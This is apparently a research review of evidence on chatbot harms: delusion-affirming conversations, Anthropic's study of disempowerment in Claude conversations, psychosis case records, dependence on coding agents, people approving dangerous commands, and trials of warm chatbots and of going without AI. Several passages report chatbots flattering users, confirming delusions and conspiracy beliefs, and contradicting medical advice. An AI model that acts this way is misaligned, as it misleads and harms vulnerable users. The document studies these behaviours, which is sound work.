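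This is good evidence that persona drift can contribute to delusional conversations, since preventing it changed the replies. But a model can leave its usual character harmlessly. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The team used simulated users and did not test GPT-4o or any other leading commercial model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a Llama model talking to itself drifted within eight rounds, so the tendency isn't limited to newer models.

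*DelusionEval* (2026) is closer to real use because it starts from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. It cuts the transcripts off at 677 points and has current chatbots write the next replies. The chatbots still showed behaviours associated with such spirals. The test can show how a model responds once a conversation has gone wrong, but not how often conversations would go wrong if users talked to that model from the start.

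### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic, which makes Claude, can look at conversations that users haven't posted or donated. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. AI models classified the conversations and summarised them in groups to protect users' privacy.

The team divides "disempowerment" into three kinds, which it illustrates with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. In reality distortion, the person comes to believe something false, such as that the forest is only scrubland. In value judgement distortion, they know the facts, but the AI's view of what matters replaces their own. In action distortion, they know the facts and still want to protect the forest, but they submit an AI-written comment that doesn't reflect their position.

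A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for each distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for reality distortion is severe, for example, when the AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. The same rating applies to value judgment distortion when a user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance, and to action distortion when a user hands it decisions in many parts of life. The team also looked for signs that a distortion had already happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

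| Kind of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Their classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels. A one-level error could label a moderate case as severe, so the rates are better treated as rough estimates.

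The risk was greatest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 percent of which had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion. The figure was about 5 percent for conversations about health or society and under 1 percent for those about software. Because software made up about 40 percent of all conversations, the overall rate understates the risk for people who use Claude mainly for personal advice.

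Some of the severe cases resemble those on the forums. Claude told users that they were prophets or divine beings, or agreed that relatives and intelligence services were stalking them, using words such as "CONFIRMED". It more often agreed enthusiastically with what users already believed than invented claims itself. Most cases involving beliefs about reality escalated during the conversation, while those involving value judgements usually stayed at the same level. In the value judgement cases, users kept asking who was right in a quarrel, and Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". In cases involving actions, Claude wrote complete romantic messages that users apparently sent unchanged, and a few users later wrote that "it wasn't me".

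The team also measured four "amplifying factors", conditions that aren't disempowering themselves but might make distortion more likely:

- Authority projection, in which a user treats Claude as a superior, sometimes addressing it as "Master".
- Attachment, such as regarding Claude as a romantic partner.
- Reliance and dependency, in which a user struggles to get through the day without it.
- Vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, bereavement or isolation.

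Severe vulnerability was the most common, at about one conversation in 300. The more severe any of these factors was, the more often a conversation had the potential for distortion, and the more often distortion seemed to have occurred. This is a correlation, and a person in crisis may be easier to mislead but may also ask the kinds of questions Claude handles badly.

The reliance category is close to dependence. Some users consulted Claude before almost everything they did, and one group's summary includes the question "should I shower or eat first". In roughly a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other support was absent, estranged or rejected. In most, the user had some support and Claude filled the gaps.

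Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief. The share was well below average only when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgements had been distorted, probably because those signs often included regret.

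Training Claude simply to earn users' approval could therefore make distortion more common. However, in a test on 360 artificial prompts, a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged the risky ones. Users' approval doesn't seem to carry over fully into training, but this scoring didn't protect users either.

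### The rise during 2025

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 rated conversations, because Anthropic keeps these longer than most conversations. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Signs of actual distortion also became more common over the summer, then declined at the end of the period.

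These figures may reflect a change in who rated conversations, or why. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 500 complaints about faulty answers and 20 conversations in which Claude encouraged a doubtful belief. If a better model halves the complaints, the same 20 conversations rise from 2 percent of the ratings to almost 2.7 percent, even though Claude encourages doubtful beliefs no more often. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility. Vulnerable users may also have started rating more often, or people may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems.

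A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within the highest-risk topics. But better answers could have reduced ordinary complaints within those topics too.

The study's larger limitation is that it looked at conversations one at a time. It can show that a person says Claude has opened their eyes to a conspiracy, but not whether they still believe it a month later. It could also miss someone whose values shifted slightly in each of 200 conversations, none of which looked alarming. The study found no actual value judgement distortion in the December sample, but this is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

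### Whether a new model explains both rises

Reddit posts about Spiral Personas surged at the start of April 2025, about two months before the sharp rise in Claude's feedback data. The evidence on timing is better here than for compulsive use because Anthropic's data begin before the Reddit surge. However, the two rises involved different companies' products. Anthropic also counted everything from conspiracy theories to breakup scripts, so few of the conversations behind the Claude trend may have involved an awakened persona.

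One change of model can't explain both rises directly, because OpenAI's March update didn't alter Claude, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 until May. Two separate changes might explain them, since both companies had trained models using human ratings, which can reward agreement, and each could have released a model more inclined to validate its users. But Sharma and colleagues found that the rate rose over several months instead of jumping when the new models came out, and they don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

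Users may also have brought the behaviour to Claude from other services. Lopez describes "spores", files that define a persona so that its user can recreate it on another service, and Claude was one of those services. People who moved would appear on the forum first and in Claude's records later, even if the behaviour hadn't spread to ordinary users. A few thousand of them probably couldn't account for a rise across health, relationships and other topics, but they could account for some of the most extreme cases.

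The trends after August also count against a single cause. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and activity on the forums declined, but the potential for distortion in Claude's rated conversations kept rising overall, although signs of actual distortion eventually fell. ChatGPT's records for March and April 2025 would be a much better test. OpenAI later published weekly estimates of psychosis and emotional attachment among its users, but these can't show what changed that spring.

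### Clinical evidence

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they found 28 patients (0.013 percent) whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it.

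In 64 percent of the cases linked to chatbots, the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and it rarely seemed to trigger new ones. Sixty-one percent of these patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29 percent of those who only had delusions about AI. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. A chatbot that always has an answer may be particularly risky for them.

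Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. If cases had been spread evenly over the whole period, about 16 would have come after the release. The excess fits the theory that GPT-4o's flattery did harm, but by then far more people were using chatbots and clinicians were more likely to ask about them. The total could also be too low if many patients never mentioned their chatbot.

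*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Excerpts from his conversations show a chatbot supporting his delusions and contradicting medical advice. Drugs had brought on the episode, so the case is evidence that a chatbot can make treatment harder, but not that it can cause psychosis by itself.

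*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's vulnerability and heavy use combine with the chatbot's flattery and invented facts to produce delusions. The Vanderbilt cases fit this explanation reasonably well. But *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Proving it would require at least following people from before they began using a chatbot heavily and comparing them with similar people who didn't. Neither Anthropic's study nor the hospital records contain such data.

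The awakened personas appeared before the rise in Claude's feedback data, but some patients at Vanderbilt had developed psychosis linked to chatbots before the forums became popular. Commenters on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* also pointed to earlier chatbots that had claimed to be conscious. The forums were a poor predictor, since anyone relying on their decline in August 2025 would have expected the potential for distortion on Claude to fall soon.

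The case for a shared cause is stronger. Chatbots affirmed users' doubtful beliefs both in the logs of people who had been harmed and in everyday conversations that Anthropic sampled, and users tended to approve of the affirmation. Few people will come to believe that they have awakened a machine, but many more will ask a chatbot whether they were right in an argument, and the chatbot may agree too readily.

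## Dependence among heavy users of AI agents

People who mourned an AI companion missed a particular character, but a programmer can come to depend on an AI agent without feeling any affection for it, by handing it their work. For example, a programmer might start by reading every bug fix an agent writes before accepting it, and six months later accept most of them unread. If the agent goes down for a day after a year of use, they may find that they can no longer trace a fault through their own program. Or they may still be able to, but dislike doing it so much that they wait for the agent to come back.

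Losing the skill or willingness to work alone is hard to recognise as dependence, because agents are meant to take over work. Similarly, most people with a washing machine wouldn't want to go back to washing clothes by hand, but people rarely call them dependent on it.

### Trust, habit and dependence

Someone who approves almost everything an agent does and refuses to work without it may have good reasons to trust a better tool. They may also be approving out of habit, without considering whether the agent is reliable, or they may be dependent on it. The difference should become visible when the agent attempts something dangerous or is unavailable.

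| Explanation | When the agent attempts something dangerous | When the agent is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | The user, or a reliable automatic check, usually stops it | The work takes longer, but the user can still do it |
| Habit | The user often approves it without reading | The user misses the agent at first, then adjusts |
| Dependence | The user may no longer know enough to spot it | The user can't do work they once could, or avoids it, and the distress doesn't pass |

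Irritation at losing an agent doesn't by itself show dependence, since anyone would miss a tool that saves them hours. A good test would measure people's skills before they start using an agent, later take it away for several weeks, and track their work and mood. Nobody seems to have done this yet, so the evidence is incomplete.

### Enthusiasts' accounts in early 2026

In February 2026, Francesco Bonacci, a software engineer who founded Cua AI, warned on X of "vibe coding paralysis". Vibe coding means telling an AI in plain language what to build and letting it write the code. Bonacci wrote that "the more capability you have, the more you feel compelled to use it", and that his attention became so fragmented that he finished less. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) also quotes Steve Yegge, a longtime programming blogger, who called the way AI encourages overwork an "AI vampire".

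Yegge released Gas Town, a tool for running many coding agents at once, on New Year's Day. One early user felt stressed just watching it, because too much was happening to follow. Bonacci's account sounds the most like compulsion, but he doesn't describe trying to stop and failing.

Posts like these led Bedard, Kropp and colleagues to survey 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026). Of those who used AI at work, 14 percent said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that people with several tools or agents were most at risk, and describes them as early adopters. A finance director in the survey had gone back and forth with AI for so long that they couldn't tell whether the result made sense, and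 had to leave it until the next day.

The 14 percent is a generous count because the question asked whether this had ever happened, so a single episode was enough. The wording also specified the cause of the fatigue, a problem the survey's other questions avoided. Workers whose AI use needed a lot of oversight reported 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload than those whose use needed little.

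Many of these workers were exhausted because they were still checking the agent's work, which distinguishes their exhaustion from the kind of dependence in which people stop checking. Exhaustion could lead to dependence if tired people began to approve whatever the agent proposed, but the survey didn't follow anyone over time.

Some heavy use also reflects pressure from employers. Axios reports that some companies consider AI use in performance reviews. According to The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore*, Amazon had a leaderboard of token use but scrapped it (tokens are the units of text in which companies measure AI use). Someone who runs four agents because their manager counts tokens may be glad to stop.

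### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. People who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The study, published the following February, covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

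Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply technical information it lacked, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

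Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports the view that such trust is justified. The study examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When users appeared to be experts in the task, the agent took about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices. If people delegated mainly because they couldn't do the work, novices should have delegated the most. Experts' sessions also reached verified success, such as passing tests, about twice as often. But Claude rated both the expertise and the success, and it may have treated confident instructions as a sign of knowledge.

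Anthropic's approval figures don't show how much any one person changed. People who reached 750 sessions may have been unusually trusting from the start, and those who found the agent unreliable may have given up sooner. The figures also leave out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that enthusiasts took up in early 2026, so they can't show whether its users similarly stopped checking its actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence of habit. Users approved 97 percent of the agent's permission requests, which could be right if nearly all the requests were safe. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in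 a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also making a case for its automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Still, the decline over a session fits with people no longer reading a message they have seen dozens of times. But real users rejected Claude Code's work plans 39 percent of the time, so they seem to click through small, repetitive requests out of habit more than they defer to the agent in general.

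### Unwillingness to work without AI

METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, accidentally discovered developers' unwillingness to work without AI (METR, 2026). In early 2025, it had found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. That August, it began a second experiment with 57 developers, who chose tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

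This time, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another said "my head's going to explode" if he or she did too much the old way, and compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

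When METR tried to repeat its study, it collected data on more than 800 tasks but judged the results unreliable because the developers and tasks missing from the data were probably the ones AI helped most. The Next Web overstated the problem when it wrote that METR couldn't repeat the study because developers refused to participate.

METR thinks most of the reluctance came from developers' expectation that AI would save them time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. If that estimate was right, avoiding them was sensible.

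METR's first study showed that developers aren't very good at estimating how much time AI saves them. In its second study, AI cut the time on tasks by an estimated 18 percent for developers who had been in the original study and 4 percent for new recruits, but both estimates were consistent with no saving. METR believes the true saving was larger because developers held back some tasks. Developers' reluctance to work without AI may therefore have been largely justified, but METR didn't measure whether they had become worse at working without it, or how they felt after a week of doing so.

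*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what happens when AI is taken away. In August 2026, an Indian IT services company removed participating employees' usual AI tools without warning. The researchers had randomly assigned 6,806 employees to work for a day with strong AI, weaker AI or no AI, with 849 in the last group. The trial's registration doesn't include results. The trial's main outcome is a score on programming tasks, which should show how much AI helps, but a single day is too short to distinguish dependence from a passing habit. The registration also doesn't describe any measure of how well these employees programmed before they had AI.

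### Loss of skill

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with an unfamiliar Python library (a package of ready-made code). Half could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which would write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group averaged 67 percent. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

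Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reported that the largest gap was on questions about finding errors. This is worrying because people who supervise an agent need to notice when its code is wrong. A person who relies on an agent too early may never learn how to check its work.

Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted them into six patterns. In three of them, people kept thinking for themselves, for instance by asking for explanations, and average scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent. In the other three, which included handing over the whole task, averages ranged from 24 to 39 percent. But only 26 people had the assistant, or about four per pattern. They also chose how to use it, and people who ask good questions may learn more with or without AI.

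Learning a new library for half an hour is also different from losing a skill after a year with an agent. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) did take the help away, though its task was similarly limited. Participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who had asked did worse once the help was gone, and their earlier results with AI overestimated how well they could do alone. Participants who reasoned more for themselves gained more ability. The study varied the cost of asking, and people asked more when it was lower, but they still chose whether to ask, so some may have asked because they were already struggling.

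Crowston, a researcher who studies how AI affects the way developers learn, told Scientific American that there is now a "very odd disconnect between performance and learning". This disconnect makes loss of skill hard to detect in ordinary work, because a developer with an agent may finish more every month while becoming less able to do any of it alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that companies' usage records have the same problem, since they show people using existing skills but not whether they are forming new ones.

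Most evidence about the loss of existing skills is self-reported. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who were among the earliest heavy users of coding agents, and interviewed 53 of them. One said they were "for sure atrophying" as a software engineer, but thought the skills could come back and were no longer needed. Another sometimes solved problems without Claude to stay sharp. A third wasn't worried, because trying ideas faster had helped them learn. More than half of respondents said they could fully hand over no more than 20 percent of their work, so most were still supervising closely. Their answers weren't anonymous, and their employer sells Claude.

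Agents can also expand what people can do. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI had made possible for them. Almost 37 percent described work they couldn't do before, and developers reported learning new skills with AI. The survey asked about gains, so it can't show whether they outweigh losses. For example, a programmer could learn to design web pages with an agent while forgetting how to debug a database.

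### From early users to other workers

Enthusiasts' accounts of exhaustion appeared only a few weeks before the survey of ordinary workers, which came out in early March 2026. Bedard and colleagues investigated the problem because of those posts. They asked workers whether they had ever experienced it, so some may have felt it before Bonacci did. The exhaustion wasn't confined to programmers. Marketing staff reported it most often, at 26 percent, and legal staff least often, at 6 percent.

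Delegation has spread more visibly. By June 2026, Claude Code users were averaging 20 hours a week with it, and the fastest-growing groups outside software were managers, salespeople and lawyers. In a typical session, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. The newer users outside software had still chosen a specialised tool, so they may be more like the early enthusiasts than like their own colleagues.

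Letting the agent work without asking for approval was once a choice that experienced users made. On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. This is weak evidence that ordinary workers have come to trust agents, because the company made the decision for them. They also got an automatic check that many enthusiasts had worked without, so the practice may be safer for them than it was for the enthusiasts. Agents can still make serious mistakes, and Rowe and colleagues list privacy and security breaches by agents among the harms that Reddit users increasingly described.

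Early users' behaviour was a poor guide to later use in at least one respect. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled, so a forecast based on the earlier trend would have been wrong. Anthropic suggests that the newcomers used the agent differently, and that people had returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work. There are no repeated measurements of skill or distress in either group from which to make a forecast.

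The evidence that the same causes could affect ordinary workers is stronger. The testers who approved dangerous commands and the people who learned less with AI weren't recruited from among agent enthusiasts, and they showed these effects within a single session.

Studying enthusiasts may even lead us to underestimate loss of skill. METR's developers typically had ten years' experience, so they had learned to program before agents existed. A senior engineer at Anthropic said they would worry more about their own abilities if they were earlier in their career. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to teams for elite contests. If that pattern holds at work, beginners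 who start with an agent are most at risk, and they will have no earlier level of skill to compare themselves with.

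## Heavy and ordinary users compared in platform records and trials

Suppose a woman who uses ChatGPT for ten minutes a day loses her job and starts talking to it for three hours a day. If people on companion forums differ from ordinary users only in how much they use AI, their problems come from the amount of use, and she will probably develop some of them. If they are a different kind of person, she may have longer conversations without developing those problems, and the forums would mostly help predict harm to people like their members.

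To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to assign how much people use a chatbot. Company records can't be used for this, because users chose their own level of use. Most trials can't either, because researchers assign the chatbot but let participants decide how much to use it.

### Voice users in ChatGPT's records

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released the first large body of evidence, an analysis of ChatGPT's records and a randomised trial. For the records analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) examined people who talked to ChatGPT aloud in Advanced Voice Mode. Anyone among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on a given day counted as a "power user" from then on. The comparison group was a random sample of voice users. Software checked more than 3 million conversations for signs such as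 loneliness, dependence and pet names, without any person reading them.

Power users showed all of these signs more often, in some cases more than twice as often. But the comparison group wasn't typical of ChatGPT's users. In a preliminary check of about 400,000 conversations, most of the signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text.

Heavy use also didn't necessarily mean emotional use. Someone who practises Spanish aloud for two hours a day could be a power user without feeling anything for the chatbot. Among the roughly 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority showed most of the signs in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations.

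The two groups also gave broadly similar answers to a survey with 4,076 replies. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but this was a minority view in both groups. The survey was a pop-up on the website that people could ignore, so it has some of the same selection problems as a forum.

Phang and colleagues also followed power users for up to three months. In most of them, signs of attachment became less frequent or hardly changed, but in a few they became steadily more frequent. If heavy use steadily made people attached, the signs should have increased in more of them. However, some may have become attached before they entered the power-user group, and the records couldn't show whether an increase came from the chatbot or from something like a divorce.

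### The 28-day trial

The trial, described in full by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which produced nine groups of about 109 people.

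Among people who used the chatbot equally, those who spoke with it in either of its two voices ended the month less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything. A reader of companion forums would not have predicted either result.

Even these comparisons are not purely experimental, because the researchers adjusted for daily use, which averaged 6.2 minutes with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes with text. The voice itself probably caused some of the extra use, so adjusting for it gives up part of the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

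The most widely reported result concerns how long people talked beyond the daily minimum, which the researchers did not randomise. People who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, with more signs of compulsive use. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time, the heaviest users showed significant increases in dependence and problematic use and a decline in socialising.

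People who were already lonely may have talked to ChatGPT more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but this doesn't account for events during the study. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more because of the breakup.

The trial also provides little evidence about extreme use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. Dependence was low when first measured, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the researchers took that measurement after a week of use and so missed any earlier change. Across all participants, loneliness and socialising both fell over the month, but the trial had no group that used no AI, so the season could explain both changes.

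According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an article on the MIT Media Lab's website, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. Safety researchers had suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions, but the idea made no progress for months. A reminder is a small intervention, and a correlation among heavy users was probably reason enough to try one, even though the critics had reasonable doubts about cause and effect.

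### A warmer chatbot, assigned at random

A forum can't show whether affectionate chatbots make people attached or whether people prone to attachment seek out affectionate chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, separated the two by randomly assigning how affectionate each person's chatbot was. The participants were the 2,028 British adults AISI had surveyed about their emotional use of AI. The team had chosen them to match the census, so they were much closer to ordinary users than the members of any forum.

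The team controlled the chatbot's manner by adding a steering vector, a set of numbers, to the internal activations of an open model, Llama 3.1, as it wrote. They multiplied the vector by one of five numbers, or "doses". At +1, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and took a strong interest in the user. At 0, it behaved normally, and at −1 it was cold and formal. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved as if it had a dose of about 0.3.

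Each person talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomized whether the conversations were about personal topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier ones.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | 11 points higher out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
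| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional and social health after a month | No measurable difference |

The warmer versions therefore lost much of their appeal but still left people more attached. Attachment peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5 and was lower at 1, perhaps because people found so much affection from a machine off-putting. A very affectionate companion app may be a worse guide to the risk from general chatbots than its users' complaints suggest, since a moderately friendly assistant could produce more attachment.

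About 23 percent of participants came to like the chatbot less but mind separation from it more, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign that dependency is forming. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one. The estimate rises to one more in every 11 when people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot are compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

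One in 23 is a difference of only about four percentage points, so the pattern must also have been fairly common among people with cold chatbots. The pattern is based on the direction in which someone's ratings moved, so a person could fit it without losing any sleep or neglecting a friend.

Discussing personal matters for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics did. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ), which is too small for most people to notice.

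To study the length of exposure, Kirk and colleagues recruited another 1,506 people who had only one conversation and returned a month later. At the end, everyone could take extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot. Of the people who had talked to it for a month, 44 percent did, and their odds of saying goodbye were twice those of people who had talked to it once. But the researchers didn't assign people at random to a month or a single session, so this comparison is weaker than the comparisons between warm and cold chatbots.

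In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether such changes are limited to people who wanted an AI in the first place. In two experiments, people recalled an emotional event and chose whether to discuss it with a human or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in the future, whether or not they had wanted it at first.

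Shi and colleagues also examined the 981 people in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Over the 28 days, participants' preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. People who would never have joined a companion forum can therefore move slightly closer to its members' preferences.

### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to randomising the amount of use. The researchers took 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked their access to more than 30 AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Most participants were ordinary users, in that 84 percent used ChatGPT mainly for productivity and only about 3 percent of the conversation topics collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

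The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and met more people in person. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although almost three in ten participants had dropped out by then. The two-week group's mood, general wellbeing and time spent working didn't change measurably.

Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Forums are unlikely to show the loss of such conversations when people ask ChatGPT instead. People may post about missing a companion, but they have little reason to post about a question they didn't ask a colleague.

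The effect of stopping on loneliness was unrelated to how many minutes a day people said they used AI. If harm rose steadily with daily use, the heaviest users should have gained the most. The effect was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, possibly because they had built more of their routines around ChatGPT.

That result counts against a simple curve for loneliness, but it doesn't rule one out for dependence. The trial accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so anyone who couldn't bear to stop probably never enrolled. METR lost some of the developers most reluctant to work without AI in a similar way. The trial's participants also knew which group they were in, and those who had agreed to two weeks without AI may have made a point of seeing friends.

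Longer studies have had to rely on observation. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about a year. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those with heavier use at the end had lower wellbeing, apparently in large part because they spent less time with other people. But the researchers measured later chatbot use and time with people in the same survey, so some users may have turned to a chatbot because their friends had moved away. A quarter of those who replied had given up Character.AI, so even on a roleplay platform heavy dependence wasn't the usual outcome.

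Some chatbots appear to make people less lonely. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, loneliness fell faster among students given Flourish, the wellness app that didn't try to stop people leaving, than among students without it. De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. Relief and dependence can occur together. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes earlier research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other companion users but had more problematic use.

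Forum members are probably not an entirely different kind of person, because in the trials a warmer chatbot or a brief personal conversation shifted ordinary people in the same direction. But the effects don't appear to rise with use in the same way for everyone. Most of ChatGPT's heaviest voice users showed few signs of attachment, and the average effects in the trials were small. Similar causes probably act on everyone but affect some people far more than others. The effect of three hours a day on an ordinary person remains unknown, and researchers could hardly assign anyone to that much use.

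### OpenAI's estimates of rare problems

Small average effects can hide severe problems in a few people, and a trial with 1,000 participants would probably miss a problem that affects one in 1,000. A company with hundreds of millions of users can look for such problems directly, but OpenAI apparently didn't until 2025. An article carried by both Khaleej Times and the MIT Media Lab reports that when ChatGPT began drawing some people into disturbing conversations, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems like fraud and foreign influence, but not for psychological distress.

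OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gave the company's first estimates. About 0.15 percent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that the second figure meant 560,000 people, based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. On the same basis, the first would be about 1.2 million.

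Signs of attachment appeared in 0.03 percent of messages. If the users who showed these signs sent at least as many messages as the average user, no more than a fifth of their messages contained them. Most of their messages were presumably about other things, which fits the mixture of practical help and intimacy that members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI describe.

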